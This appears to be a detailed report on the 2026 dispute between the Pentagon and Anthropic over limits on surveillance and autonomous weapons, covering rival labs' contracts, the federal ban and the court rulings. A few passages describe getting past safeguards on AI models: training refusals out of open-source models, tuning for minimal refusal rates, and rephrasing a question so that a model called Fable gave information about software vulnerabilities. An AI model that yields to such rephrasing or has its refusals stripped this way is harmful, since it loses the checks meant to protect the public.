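Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, although his own memorandum had given the department until July, more than four months away, to introduce the new contract language. The court's account of the meeting does not explain the short deadline.

Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. The threats make more sense as two ways of pressing Anthropic to sign. They are partly compatible, because a military can depend on a product while distrusting the company that makes it, which is more worrying than either alone. But forcing a distrusted company to keep supplying new versions would make little sense.

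A designation would make refusal expensive but leave Anthropic free to refuse, whereas compulsion under the Defense Production Act would take the choice away. Even so, the Act might have given the Pentagon less than it seems, because Anthropic's limits were contractual and the Pentagon already had working copies of Claude. An order could remove the legal obstacle to using those copies for surveillance or autonomous weapons. To get a version trained not to refuse such work, the government would have had to make Anthropic's engineers build one, which is a much more doubtful use of a law about supplying goods and services. No court had to rule on this, because Hegseth chose the designation.

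Amodei answered on 26 February, a day before the deadline. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request" and that, to the company's knowledge, the two restrictions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. He said Anthropic would prefer to keep serving the Pentagon with both in place. If the Pentagon wanted to replace Claude, he said, the company would help with the transition and keep its models available for as long as necessary, on the terms it had already proposed.

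The Pentagon could have accepted that offer and moved to another supplier at its own pace. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, a little over an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

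## What OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed to in 2026

xAI accepted the term that Anthropic refused at least four days before Hegseth's deadline. A defense official confirmed on 23 February that the company had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems for "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then Claude had been the only model there. Officials admitted that replacing it would be very difficult, and it wasn't clear that Grok could do all of its work, but the Pentagon now had a second supplier.

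Little else about xAI's terms is public. The company did not answer Axios's questions, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release xAI's classified-network contract. xAI probably gave up little by accepting the "all lawful use" standard, since its written rules had never mentioned the military. Those rules did forbid customers to "critically harm" human life, but the contract presumably overrides that ban because military operations can involve deliberate killing.

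Administration officials insisted that OpenAI and Google would have to accept the same standard. One source told Axios that OpenAI was "not close" to a deal, but OpenAI signed one four days later.

### OpenAI's contract language

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon late on Friday 27 February, hours after President Trump's order against Anthropic. He said the Pentagon had agreed to OpenAI's safety limits, which were similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). The next day OpenAI published parts of the contract and named three "red lines". Under these, the Pentagon could not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

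The Pentagon had apparently given OpenAI what it had just punished Anthropic for requesting, which Laperruque (2026) called "perplexing" in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*. The contract language explains much of this, because it lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits in the first version cover only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids.

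The contract's weapons clause bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons on their own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". As Warren pointed out in her July letter, no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike. If the Pentagon wanted drones that find and kill enemy soldiers without further approval, and the drones had passed both senior reviews, no rule would require human control. The clause wouldn't apply, so OpenAI couldn't claim a breach. Anthropic's restriction would have barred the same drones.

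The contract also repeats the directive's requirement that AI in weapons be rigorously tested. If the Pentagon skipped the tests, OpenAI could claim a breach of contract, but only if someone told the company.

The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness. It covers only decisions that already need human approval, so it would stop a social credit system only if an existing rule required a person to approve the scores.

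The first version's surveillance terms required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Executive Order 12333 (the main presidential order on intelligence work) and the Pentagon's own directives. They also barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Laperruque replied that those authorities have rarely prevented large surveillance programs. The government used one of the statutes, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade.

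Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported that the clause also did not explicitly cover publicly available information. If a Pentagon office used a model to profile a whole city's residents from purchased data, a government lawyer could argue that openly sold data isn't "private information" and that a project with a supervisor and written procedures isn't "unconstrained".

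### What happens if the law changes

Anthropic had worried that a promise to obey the law would weaken whenever the law changed. OpenAI answered that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to the present standards even if it later relaxes them. But Samir Jain, a critic of the deal, told Fortune (2026) that nothing OpenAI had released "would prevent those policies from being changed going forward".

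The published wording mostly supports Jain. Only Directive 3000.09 is cited with a date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the two sides meant that version. The years attached to the statutes are part of their names, and Congress has amended both many times. The executive order is cited without a date, and any president can replace it. A phrase like "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires" most naturally refers to whatever rule is in force when someone uses the model.

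When President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive in June 2026, OpenAI could fairly have argued that the old testing requirements would still apply to its models. But the old version had no rule requiring human approval, so keeping to it would give OpenAI only limited help.

### The March amendment

The first version of the contract lasted a weekend. After widespread criticism, Altman approached Under Secretary Emil Michael and the two sides agreed to add language, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman announced the change by posting a staff memo on X, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. He later called the rushed negotiation a mistake.

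Under the new text, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The text also states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), that phrase was among the most important changes because the original wording could have allowed the Pentagon to use personal data from brokers.

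On an ordinary reading, this wording forbids the city-wide profiles even if buying the files is legal. That prohibition was the main thing Anthropic wanted from its surveillance restriction. The Pentagon agreed to the wording within days of excluding Anthropic, so it can't have found every limit beyond existing law unacceptable.

Laperruque still found several gaps. The government generally treats collection of Americans' data in a bulk purchase as incidental, so the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow a lot of surveillance. He cited U.S. Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If just 1% of them were American, the military acquired sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking.

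He also pointed out that the government has long defined surveillance as the collection of data, and maintains that searching data it already holds doesn't count. If that definition applied here, an officer could ask ChatGPT to trace travel patterns across the stretches of the border that the government has designated "National Defense Areas". OpenAI could reasonably reply that the amendment mentions the "procurement *or use*" of commercial data, and a search is surely a use. The Pentagon's best counterargument is that the clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a lawful project by definition can't break it.

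An outsider would also find it hard to check what is lawful. According to Laperruque, the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that its data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and no independent court has ruled on them. OpenAI could therefore end up arguing over a legal opinion it isn't allowed to read.

If the law changes, the surveillance ban should still hold up better than the weapons clause because, as written, it applies whether or not another rule forbids the use.

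In the same update, OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement. A supplier can enforce this limit more easily than most because it depends on who the customer is, not on the customer's intentions or on surveillance law. But intelligence officers serve on joint task forces with other troops, and Laperruque asked what would stop an agency from having another Pentagon office run its requests.

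Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, was blunter, telling The Intercept (2026), "I'm not confident in the language at all," and adding that he didn't believe some of it. He noted that excluding the spy agencies would seem to keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence analysis during a war. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point is good. The Pentagon was in a hurry to replace Claude, so it had good reason to ask for that second agreement soon.

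Neither side had formally signed the new language as of 3 March, according to Axios. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines. His statement doesn't show whether the agreement contains the exact March wording, and the contract The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February.

### Hosting, classifiers and cleared staff

From the start, OpenAI relied on technical control as well as the agreement's wording. It claimed "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's", and based that claim mostly on technical control. The company said it would run the models in the cloud with its own "safety stack" (classifiers and other protective software) and keep "full discretion" over it. It would not supply models without safety training. Cleared engineers would work with the military,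 and cleared safety researchers would stay "in the loop".

If that description is accurate, OpenAI can detect and block forbidden requests and update its classifiers as new kinds of misuse appear, regardless of what surveillance law permits. Anthropic could not detect and block such requests with Claude Gov.

The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI has full discretion over its classifiers, and the published clauses don't establish which prevails when a classifier blocks a use that the Pentagon considers lawful. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that administration officials had complained that the military could not litigate individual uses with Anthropic before or after the fact. A blocked request on OpenAI's system could start the same kind of argument, possibly in the middle of an operation.

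The redacted "System Oversight" section of the February contract might contain the answer. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that their terms differ, because the government had not yet released those companies' classified-network contracts.

OpenAI also argued that a cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, which "would require edge deployment". This claim is too strong, because a model in a data center could pick a target from a drone's video and radio back the coordinates with no person involved. An enemy can jam that radio link, so a military that wants a dependable autonomous weapon will usually put the software on board. The fully autonomous drones that The New York Times described in August ran their software on Nvidia chips, according to The Intercept. Cloud hosting therefore keeps OpenAI's models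 out of weapons that need the software on board, but not out of command software that chooses targets for other weapons. The limit would survive any change to Directive 3000.09, though the two companies' lawyers could remove it with a contract amendment.

The cleared staff may be the most useful safeguard for learning what the military does. An OpenAI engineer at a combatant command might notice a project that no classifier would flag because each request looks harmless by itself. But the engineer's job is to help troops use the system, and secrecy rules would prevent them from discussing a classified project with reporters or most colleagues at OpenAI. The company would also need the Pentagon's permission to keep its people there.

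OpenAI's last resort is to terminate the contract. Any supplier considering that in 2026 had Anthropic's experience to think about.

Dario Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". That fairly describes the original weapons clause, which adds almost nothing to existing policy. It is a less fair description of the classifiers and the hosting, which could stop a use that Anthropic's stricter wording could only forbid. How much they stop in practice depends on redacted terms and on whether OpenAI would be willing to block a paying customer that disagreed with it. OpenAI said that other labs had reduced their technical guardrails and relied on usage policies, a description that reasonably fits Claude Gov.

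OpenAI opposed the supply-chain designation and asked the government to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Google got much less in its own agreement two months later.

### Google's agreement

The Pentagon may use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Google confirmed the deal on 28 April. The Next Web reported that the deal provides access through an API, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Gemini.

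The contract does mention the two uses that Anthropic refused. Under the clause, Google's system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control", and the Pentagon "should not" use it that way. According to The Decoder, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that this phrasing carries no legal weight. He said it signals that such a use would be unwelcome, but not that it would breach the contract.

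Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The word "appropriate" causes the same problem in the Pentagon's directive. Google's clause is also grammatically ambiguous, because the words about oversight may apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. If they do, the clause doesn't even discourage mass surveillance that an official supervises.

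The agreement does not give Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), so the Pentagon can ask it to loosen a filter that blocks a lawful use. Google therefore couldn't enforce its stated limits even if it detected a violation. The clause containing those limits prohibits nothing, so a change in the law would hardly affect it.

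Such a clause might still make a careful officer hesitate or give a military lawyer something to cite. In its public reply, Google did not claim that the clause would do more. The company said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of firms supporting national security on classified and unclassified projects, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

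The Next Web noted a Bloomberg report, published on the day of the deal, that Google had quietly left a $100 million contest involving drone swarms. A developer can refuse to build a particular system in this way without a contract clause, and nobody has to monitor the refusal. But this works only for projects that need the developer's engineers. Once the Pentagon has general access to Gemini, it can try many things without asking Google to build anything.

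### The staff letters

More than 580 Google employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai the day before Google confirmed the deal, urging him to refuse classified work on these terms. In 2018, about 4,000 signatures and several resignations helped end Google's part in Project Maven. This time the leadership "dug in its heels", according to Fortune (2026). The employees had fewer signatures and almost no time, because they wrote only after news of the likely deal leaked, and they no longer had a company pledge against weapons work to cite.

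Earlier in the year, almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to relax its two bans, according to Townhall. OpenAI's management changed its contract within days, but the public and outside experts were protesting as well as staff, so it's hard to say how much the letter contributed. OpenAI had also published its clauses, so critics could point to a specific omission, purchased data. Google's employees, by contrast, were objecting to a classified contract whose terms reached the public through leaks.

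### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover both SECRET and more highly classified networks, and the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the permitted use as "lawful operational use".

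DefenseScoop described all eight as signed, formal agreements, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing the details. The announcements gave no prices and didn't say when the models would become available.

Michael said the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Using several suppliers is sensible purchasing, but it also weakens each supplier's position. If OpenAI's classifiers block a project, an officer may be able to take it to Gemini or Grok.

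He added that the new group included suppliers of open-source models, which he called a new effort for the department. A customer can download such a model, run it on its own computers and train it further. The developer then can't cut off access or read logs of how the model is used, and a competent engineer can train away many of the model's refusals. The developer can only enforce its license, and only if it learns of a breach. This makes open-source models attractive to a military that wants no interference from suppliers.

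The list covers much more than chatbots, since Nvidia is best known for chips and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run large cloud services. Reflection was the odd choice because, as Warren noted in July, the startup had not yet publicly released a model. She asked Hegseth what criteria it had met.

Warren also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it had denied to Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. She cited reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, and accused the Pentagon of using the other suppliers as leverage.

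The known terms of the four companies that won awards in July 2025 differ considerably:

| Developer | Permitted uses | Stated limits | Means of enforcement | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its exclusion | Work within its usage policy, including intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Trained refusals and contract claims; no access to deployed models | Court findings and the company's statements |
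| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Weapons and high-stakes decisions, where existing rules require a human; deliberate surveillance of Americans; no intelligence agencies without a new agreement | Its own classifiers, cloud hosting, cleared staff, termination | Clauses that OpenAI published; a heavily redacted contract |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | System "not intended for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | No veto; Google adjusts safety settings on request | Press reports of the terms; Google's confirmation of the deal |
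| xAI | All lawful uses | None known | None known | Official confirmation that it signed |

### The "military-tuned" models

By September the Pentagon was using the new suppliers' models widely. Michael said that soldiers working with Palantir's Maven software liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His remarks are poor evidence of the models' quality because he had led the break with Anthropic and offered no test results.

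*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) refers to "military-tuned frontier AI models" in its subheading and calls the versions of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil "government-tuned" in its text. "Tuned" could mean that the developers trained the models again on military material, or just changed some settings and instructions. The uses described so far are modest. In the article, a person familiar with OpenAI's work mentioned filling out travel forms.

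One official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API access and couldn't work inside an email inbox, and said, "I can't build agents". Other staff had built over 100,000 agents with Google's tool by then, so the official probably meant agents that connect to other software. On this evidence, the unclassified versions were far from planning strikes or profiling a city.

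Tuning matters more on the classified networks, because a developer can reduce a model's refusals there without changing its published policy. The disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates" that The Intercept obtained concerned this kind of tuning, and redactions in OpenAI's February contract hide any later wording on the subject. Apparently, neither the Pentagon nor any of the eight companies had published a complete contract for the classified networks by early December 2026.

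## The ban on Anthropic and its removal from Pentagon systems

President Trump announced his order on Truth Social on the afternoon of 27 February 2026. He wrote that the government "will not do business with them again" and gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase out Anthropic's products. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted a second order on X a little over an hour later, at about the time his own deadline ran out. It barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

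### Whom each measure covered

These two posts were separate from the formal supply-chain risk designations, which the Pentagon made under two statutes and notified Anthropic of on 4 March. One statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252 (section 3252), lets the defense secretary keep a risky supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the Supply Chain Security Act), covers information technology more broadly.

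| Measure | Whom it covered | Stated duration | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All federal agencies | Permanent, after a six-month phase-out at agencies such as the Pentagon | A California court blocked it on 26 March |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | All companies that do business with the military, in all their dealings with Anthropic | Permanent, though the Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months | The same court blocked it on 26 March |
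| Section 3252 designation, 4 March | Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor for national security systems | Permanent, with 30 days to appeal | The same court blocked it on 26 March |
| Supply Chain Security Act designation, 4 March | Anthropic, as a supplier of the Pentagon's information systems, directly or through contractors | Immediate | It stayed in force, and a Washington appeals court upheld it on 25 September |

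Hegseth's order was by far the most dangerous for Anthropic. Amazon had invested some $8 billion in the company and committed up to $25 billion more (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Amazon also runs cloud services for the military, so the order, read literally, would have made it choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose national security models run on Amazon's servers.

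The designations were narrower than Hegseth's order. Suppose a company makes radios for the Army and uses Claude to write the radios' software, answer emails from civilian customers and check its payroll. Hegseth's order would have made it stop all three. The section 3252 designation could affect only the software. Anthropic told customers that the designation affected them only where Claude was "a direct part" of their work under a Pentagon contract. Anthropic had an interest in reading it that way, but the government described section 3252 in similar terms in court, saying that the designation excluded Anthropic from procurements "involving national security systems".

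The Pentagon did little to make this clear to its suppliers. On 5 March it announced that it had "officially informed" Anthropic that the company and its products were a supply-chain risk, a move Toropin (2026) called unprecedented. The same day, a memorandum from its chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks". The memorandum also applied the prohibition to all present and future contracts with defense companies. A contractor reading it a week after Hegseth's post could easily have concluded that any use of Claude was unsafe.

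### The July 2025 agreement

Sources conflict on whether the Pentagon canceled Anthropic's award. Gulf News reported that it had. But government lawyers argued in the California case that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and gave this as a reason not to issue a permanent injunction. Judge Rita Lin answered that the contracts had survived because her temporary injunction of 26 March had restored the earlier state of affairs.

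Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon canceled the award in March and the injunction revived it. Alternatively, the lawyers may have been speaking loosely about Anthropic's federal business as a whole. Whether the award survived probably makes little practical difference, because the injunction did not require the Pentagon to order anything from Anthropic. The department is unlikely to order new work under a prototype agreement with a supplier it is removing from its networks.

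### Agencies cut access within days

Trump's six-month phase-out was meant for agencies that relied on Claude, but most civilian agencies didn't use it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described steps by 13 of them, most within a week:

- The General Services Administration immediately suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies.
- The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the order.
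- State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove the company as a subcontractor.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model on 28 February.
- The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause any work it funded that used the company's AI.

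The departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs also acted, as did the Federal Housing Finance Agency, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court found that eight of the 13 had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products. The remaining five had suspended access or taken other steps that were not clearly final decisions.

None of these agencies had been negotiating with Anthropic over surveillance or weapons. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, lost a tool for office work because of a disagreement about autonomous warfare. The agencies could also comply fairly easily, since blocking a chatbot on a civilian network takes a firewall rule, while the Pentagon had to replace a model inside software that troops were using.

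### What contractors did

Contractors began dropping Claude before they knew what the rules were. Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of the investment firm J2 Ventures, told CNBC that ten of the firm's companies that work with the Pentagon had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases" and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Even these cautious companies seem to have done less than Hegseth's order required, since it would have made them drop Claude for civilian work too.

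The effects also spread beyond defense. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Neither designation covered that agency, so the partner was either responding to Trump's order or being cautious.

More than one hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about dealing with it. Some of its investors had similar worries. The customer figure comes from Anthropic's own sworn statements, which the government did not dispute. It includes every customer who raised concerns, and the court's account does not give the number who left.

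Trade associations for government contractors told the court about "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Complying with the ban could be harder than removing a banned camera from a building. If a company's programmers had used Claude for a year, code that the model helped write might be spread through the products the company sold to the military, and nobody had told the company whether it had to remove that code. Some of the associations' members expected to have to re-engineer their products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

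Competitors gained from this. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April, small defense AI startups were suddenly getting calls from generals, combatant commanders and wealthy investors.

### Anthropic's estimate and its actual revenue

Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures stood, it would lose "50–100 percent" of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon. It estimated that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made both forecasts to persuade a judge to stop the measures, but the government offered no evidence against them.

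The July 2025 award could account for very little of such a loss. Even $2 billion would be ten times the award's ceiling and about a thousand times what the Pentagon had committed at signing. Anthropic mainly feared losing business from private companies that also sold to the government.

Anthropic's revenue then grew from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $11.5 billion in the second, by a preliminary count, compared with $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, $2 billion is about 11 days of revenue.

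Customers also did not desert Anthropic for OpenAI, which had signed with the Pentagon on the night of the ban. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion at the end of July, up about sevenfold from the end of 2025. OpenAI's was $40 billion, though the two companies may not count revenue in the same way.

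The growth doesn't prove that Anthropic's forecast was wrong. The forecast assumed all the measures would stay in place, but after less than a month the injunction suspended three of them, including the order to contractors. Lin gave much the same answer when the government pointed to the company's rising valuation. A fast-growing company can also lose a lot of business without its total revenue falling. The figures do show that Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, because it grew while the Pentagon was removing Claude and the Supply Chain Security Act designation remained in force throughout.

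Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half from the second quarter to the third. That was slower growth than before, and the company returned to an operating loss as its costs jumped. There is no sign that the dispute caused the slowdown or the loss.

Anthropic continued to warn investors about the dispute in its prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling stock to the public. It said the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever won in court. Customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning is weak evidence of actual damage, because companies list every risk they can think of, in this case including human extinction, to protect themselves from lawsuits.

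### Removing Claude from military systems

The Pentagon was using Claude in a war when it decided to remove the model from its systems. Cameron Stanley, who by then ran CDAO, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products that American forces were using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The report appeared on 17 March, the day Under Secretary Emil Michael swore his declaration about the risk of Anthropic shutting off Claude.

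The two statements are in tension. If Michael was right, American troops were relying in combat on software that a hostile company might disable at any moment. But the Pentagon could reasonably have decided that removing it immediately would be even more dangerous.

In mid-June Hegseth posted that the Pentagon had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" three months earlier. The next day his department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, so up to a third still used them.

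On 10 September, nine days after the 180-day deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. The June percentage may not be comparable, because it referred to AI workflows in general. Neither figure measures how important the remaining work was, and the last tenth of a migration is often the hardest to replace.

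Michael also said that all the work in Palantir's software, including the Maven Smart System, had moved "months ago". The BBC reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, but its sources said Claude had still been in Maven only days before, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. He was in charge of the effort and had reason to present it as nearly finished. He may also have meant that the main Maven workloads had moved, while some units were slower to switch. The Pentagon needed somewhat more than the six months Hegseth had allowed to replace Anthropic, which had offered to help with the move.

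The California rulings did not slow this down much, if at all. Lin's injunction left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and the department's other designation was still in force. Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported in early September that Michael had posted a reminder of that designation on X about a week after Lin ruled against the government.

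### The same government and Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were asking for Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding flaws in important software before attackers do. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. The company said it had committed substantial resources to this work without charging its national security customers.

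On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, Amodei met senior White House officials for what the company called "productive and constructive" discussions about working together. News reports cited by the California court said the White House budget office was drawing up rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

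The NSA is the more surprising user because it is part of the Pentagon, and it was apparently installing an Anthropic model while the rest of the department had been told to remove the company's models. The injunction had suspended the section 3252 designation by then, but not the one under the Supply Chain Security Act. The agency may have relied on an exception, or on the fact that free access to a model isn't an ordinary purchase.

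Relations worsened again in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. This dispute was unrelated to surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to media reports that Roytburg cites, Amazon researchers had found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to give information about software vulnerabilities, and had reported this to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the restriction.

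In late August Lin wrote that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". The government had given her no evidence to explain why it would do this with a company it considered an intolerable security risk. It could reasonably have argued that an engineer can check a software flaw reported by a model before anyone acts on it, whereas a commander who depends on a model during a battle may have no time to check anything. That would be a reason to keep Claude out of some military systems, but it would not explain why the Pentagon wanted it off every network, or why Hegseth told a company that makes Army radios to stop using it for payroll.

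## What two courts ruled about a supplier that refuses

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March 2026, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes and no single court could review both designations. In San Francisco, it challenged the section 3252 designation and the orders that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had posted online. It challenged the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. A supplier can challenge its exclusion under that act only there, and only within 60 days of receiving notice, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

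This arrangement favored the Pentagon because Anthropic had to win both cases to become an eligible supplier again. Anthropic won in California in August but lost in Washington in September, and the Washington loss alone was enough to let the Pentagon keep Claude off its systems.

### One phrase, two definitions

Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that presents a "supply chain risk", and they define the term in mostly the same words. Congress wrote the first in 2010, when it worried that a globalized computer industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. It wrote the second in 2018.

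| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they may do it to | A national security system, at any stage from design to maintenance | An information technology product, at any stage from design to retirement |
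| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

An adversary is at least an opponent, while "any person" could be a loyal American company. The verbs differ too. Subverting a system always means undermining it, but "manipulate" can be innocent, as when a physiotherapist manipulates a joint, or hostile, as when a con artist manipulates a victim.

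Congress could have copied the 2010 text, so it probably chose the new words on purpose, though its reason is less clear. "Any person" could mean that hostile intent no longer matters. It could also just extend the law to saboteurs who are not obviously adversaries of the United States, such as a dishonest employee of a friendly company.

The Supply Chain Security Act and Section 3252 both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The Supply Chain Security Act also requires the Pentagon to notify the supplier and let it respond before the exclusion, unless an urgent national security interest requires the Pentagon to act first and explain afterward. Section 3252 instead requires the Pentagon to explain the exclusion to Congress, including which less intrusive measures it considered.

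### Retaliation for speech

In March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked both orders and the section 3252 designation. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her as finding no support in the statute for "the Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded" a potential adversary in such a dispute. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all of its claims, ruling without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts.

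The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for what they say. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government did not contest the second point but argued that a contract negotiation involved no speech. Lin answered that people can raise matters of great public importance while negotiating, and that the proper limits on the government's use of AI were such a matter.

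Much of the evidence about motive came from officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Under Secretary Emil Michael's memorandum of 2 March listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Officials also announced the punishment on social media before doing the paperwork. Lin thought this made little sense unless they were trying to make a public example of Anthropic.

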